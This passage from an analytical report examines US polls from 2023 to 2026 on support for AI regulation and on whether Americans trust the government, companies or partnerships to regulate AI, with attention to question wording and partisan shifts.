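| Other side | 8% not at all | 14% oppose | 15% none | 31% too far |
| Parties | Democrats 79%, Republicans 73% | Republicans 2 to 1 in favour | plurality of Republicans for thorough | Democrats 75%, Republicans 59%, with leaners |

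The 72% from May, AIPI's 56% from July and Pew's 67% do not form a trend. Support for regulation did not fall from 72% to 56%, and YouGov's question about more or less regulation suggests that, if anything, it grew that year. AIPI's 56% is best compared with the other polls about a federal agency, and only on support, because opposition depends heavily on whether people could say they were unsure.

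Most of the 31% in Pew's survey who feared that government would go too far were not opponents of regulation. That 31% amounted to about 23% of all adults, while only 8% of YouGov's respondents wanted no regulation at all. Even if all of that 8% shared the fear, about two-thirds of the people who had it either wanted some regulation or were undecided.

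## Whom Americans trust to regulate AI

YouGov does not seem to have published a question in 2023 about whom Americans trust to regulate AI. YouGov (2023), the article on the May poll, reports no question about who should regulate AI, and none of the 16 published questions from YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey from that June, covers the subject. No such question has turned up among YouGov's daily questions for the year either. One may still exist, because YouGov does not publish everything it asks and left 45 questions out of the June results alone. In July 2023, 56% of respondents told AIPI that they supported a federal agency for AI, but this does not show that they trusted such an agency to do the job well.

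The nearest measure comes from a YouGov survey of 1,043 adult citizens on 19–21 March 2024, which is easy to mistake for a 2023 poll because its results file has no year in the title. In that survey, 26% were confident in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively (7% had a great deal of confidence and 19% a fair amount), while 35% had not much confidence, 30% had none and 9% were not sure. On whether technology companies would develop AI responsibly, 28% were confident and 61% were not. The two-point difference between government and companies is too small to be meaningful.

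| March 2024 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Age 18–29 | Age 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government: great deal or fair amount | 26% | 32% | 19% | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Government: none at all | 30% | 21% | 32% | 37% | 22% | 35% |
| Companies: great deal or fair amount | 28% | 34% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| Companies: none at all | 30% | 28% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 35% |

Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to have confidence in the government, a difference within the margin of error of about nine points. The parties differed more clearly in the share with no confidence at all, which was 37% among Republicans and 21% among Democrats.

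Age made a bigger difference. In May 2023 the oldest respondents were the most likely to want heavy regulation, but in 2024 that age group had the least confidence in the government to regulate well. It also had the least confidence in companies, while the youngest group had the most confidence in both. People seem to differ more in how much they trust either institution than in which one they trust more.

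### Government or companies?

Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports a June 2023 poll of 1,023 adults drawn from a probability panel. It found that 15% trusted AI developers to act responsibly and 83% did not. Fewer, 72%, did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, and AI Impacts reports that 27% did. Distrust of companies was almost the same in every party, but distrust of the government ranged from 53% among Democrats to 88% among Republicans.

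Ipsos's 27% for government is close to YouGov's 26% nine months later, but their figures for companies differ widely, at 15% for Ipsos and 28% for YouGov. This may be partly because Ipsos reported only trust or no trust, while YouGov offered degrees of confidence. When Ipsos offered four degrees of trust in April 2023, 23% trusted companies a great deal or somewhat to develop AI carefully.

Trust in government also varies with the question. Fox News found in April 2023 that 39% of registered voters had a great deal of confidence or some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A February 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), put American confidence at 49%, compared with 45% in the United Kingdom and 86% in China. Trust is unlikely to have fallen from 49% to 27% between February and June. The three polls used different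 thresholds for trust, and "some" confidence is a low threshold.

Government has a larger advantage when polls ask who should take the lead. The Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) polled 1,208 registered voters in the spring of 2023 and found that 41% wanted Congress to be the driving force behind AI policy, 20% wanted technology companies and 39% were not sure. Change Research ran the poll for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, and the wording favoured Congress. The option for Congress included the criticism that companies' "profit motives" would otherwise drive the rules, while the option for companies praised their expertise but did not criticise Congress.

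Fewer than half of the voters chose Congress as the driving force in regulating AI, but 54% of the same voters chose a statement that Congress should act swiftly to regulate it. At least 13% of the sample therefore wanted Congress to act but did not choose it as the driving force.

AIPI's poll that July found a wider lead for government regulation. After reading brief arguments, 57% preferred it and 18% preferred industry self-regulation. A voter can prefer one regulator over the other without trusting either.

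In August 2023, the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) at Utah State University commissioned a YouGov poll, which found that Americans trusted Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple significantly more than any level of government. In the same poll, 70% agreed that a government agency needed to ensure safety before the private sector used cutting-edge AI techniques. The trust was general, and people who rely on Amazon for deliveries may not want it to decide which AI systems are safe.

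### The 82% who "don't trust" executives

The most quoted 2023 figure on trust is probably AIPI's 82%. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* presents it as the share of voters who "don't trust tech executives to regulate AI". But according to AI Impacts, respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 82% agreed while 13% disagreed.

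Love (2023), in *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey*, reported that 18% would trust technology leaders to control AI. That figure appears to be 100% minus the 82% who agreed that executives can't be trusted, which counts the roughly 5% who neither agreed nor disagreed as trusting. Even the 13% who disagreed is a doubtful measure of trust, because some of them may think only that some executives can be trusted. The same poll found that 18% preferred industry self-regulation, but that result comes from a different question and the match is a coincidence.

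Agree-disagree questions are prone to acquiescence bias, in which some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Agreeing feels more polite than contradicting and takes less effort. Reading a claim also brings to mind reasons it might be true, and the question doesn't prompt respondents to think of reasons against it. The standard check is to give half the sample the opposite statement, here that executives *can* be trusted. If 82% agreed with one version and 30% with the other, the wording would have to account for at least 12% of answers.

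AIPI's published results include no such split, but its later survey of 1,053 people allows a rougher check. In that survey, 73% agreed with the same statement about executives and 14% disagreed. Another statement pointed the other way, saying that it did not matter to the respondent whether AI had generated what they were reading or watching, and 24% agreed. Anyone who agrees with every statement must be among that 24%. Subtracting all of them from the 73% leaves 49%, still more than three times the share who disagreed. The same subtraction would reduce the 2023 figure from 82% to 58%, compared with 13% who disagreed.

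This check is imperfect, because some people may agree only with statements that sound plausible, and distrust of executives sounds more plausible than indifference to AI content. But questions in other forms also found large majorities. Ipsos asked about trusting developers, so a habit of agreeing would, if anything, have raised trust, yet 83% expressed distrust. VPA (2023), the Vanderbilt group, used a forced-choice question in September. Three-quarters said big technology companies should not have so much power over AI, and a quarter said their dominance was acceptable because they could provide better services. The split was almost identical among Democrats and Republicans.

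Most voters probably did distrust executives to regulate themselves, though 82% is likely somewhat high. AIPI's summary also dropped the "self" from "self-regulate", which matters because a voter can think well of an executive and still not want anyone to regulate themselves.

### The parties change places

Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about government regulation of AI in 2023 and 2024, but by February 2026 this had reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (June 2026) gives the share of adults with not too much or no confidence in each institution, again counting leaners with their party.

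| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Overall distrust of government rose by only five points, as a 20-point increase among Democrats was partly offset by a nine-point fall among Republicans. Overall distrust of companies did not change, although the parties moved apart there as well.

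The obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025, since the parties had already switched places by that March. Some Democrats may also have been judging policy, because people who want strict rules have good reason to doubt that a government opposed to such rules will regulate effectively. It is less clear why views of companies also split, but perhaps many people had come to see the industry and the administration as allies.

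In late 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 44% of adults trusted the US a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. The 67% figure from a few months later reflects a difference in wording rather than a jump in distrust. The earlier question was about trust in "the U.S." and the later one was about confidence in its government, and a respondent might take "the U.S." to include states and courts.

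A question that the same pollster has repeated is a safer guide to a trend. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Americans "increasingly believe" the federal government will fail to regulate AI properly, based on Fox News polls in which confidence that it would do so fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026. That three-point change is within the margin of error for samples of about 1,000, and confidence was already low in 2023.

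### Overseers other than Washington

Americans trust different parts of the government to very different degrees. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 37% trusted the US government a great deal or somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies and 58% for the military. In a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, respondents similarly trusted the military and university researchers to develop AI more than they trusted companies or the rest of the government.

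Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) directly compared several kinds of overseer in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 adults through the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% gave a score of six or more out of ten, including 48% who gave a ten.

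The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose a type of overseer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. AIPI's voters had leaned the same way in 2023. After again being given brief arguments, 41% preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation.

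Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. It could equally mean that a respondent distrusted everyone on the list, and without a "not sure" option there is no way to tell which a respondent meant. Operating an AI system is also different from regulating one, so a person might want the government to inspect powerful systems but not to run them.

A statistical model of the responses estimates how each attitude changes the odds of choosing an overseer rather than "none of the above" when other factors stay the same. Each extra point in how important people rated monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% and the US government by about 12%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. So the people who cared most about oversight were somewhat more willing than others to trust the government with AI, though they favoured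 a partnership between countries more strongly.

### Wanting rules from a regulator one distrusts

Many Americans want regulation but doubt the government's ability to carry it out. In YouGov's March 2024 survey, 81% of respondents supported Congress requiring companies to be transparent about the algorithms they use to recommend content, and 65% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Those shares add up to 146%, so at least 46% of respondents must have held both views.

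People can consistently want the government to regulate AI while having little confidence in it. Without regulation, companies decide for themselves, and in Ipsos's poll even fewer people trusted companies than trusted the government. People may prefer a poor regulator to none, just as those with a low opinion of their local police rarely want to abolish them. Some rules also depend little on officials. A law that lets people sue over harm from AI relies mainly on courts, and a labelling rule is fairly easy to check. Low confidence may even be a reason to want more regulation, if people doubt that the government will act at all. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters told Fox News in May 2026 that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, which suggests that few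 thought it had already done so.

The opposing argument is that regulation is always carried out by a particular body, and if that body is incompetent, its rules may impose costs without making anyone safer, or protect large companies that can afford lawyers from small ones that can't. On this view, a person who has no confidence at all in the government but still asks for "much more" regulation is imagining the rules she would write herself rather than the ones the government would write. The contradiction would become clear once an actual proposal named a regulator. Sargent and colleagues similarly warn that a public that supports oversight but distrusts the overseer may resist even a technically sound scheme.

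Democrats' distrust of the government on AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, but their support for more regulation hardly moved in YouGov's surveys between September 2024 and August 2025. By this partial test, demand for regulation does not depend much on trust in whoever is in charge. One would expect this result if people had decided that a bad regulator was better than none, but also if they had never thought about the regulator.

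Questions that name a regulator help to show whether people who support regulation have considered who would do it. If they had simply forgotten that someone must, support should collapse when a pollster reminds them. Support does fall when the question names a federal agency, but a majority remains. When the question offered industry self-regulation as the alternative, AIPI's voters preferred the government by three to one. Most people who want regulation therefore seem to have compared the government with the alternative already, or to reach the same answer once they do.

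Support for more AI regulation looks most inconsistent among the 30% who told YouGov they had no confidence at all in the government's ability to regulate AI. The people in this group who want more regulation may be expressing a wish for safer AI more than support for any law Congress is likely to pass.
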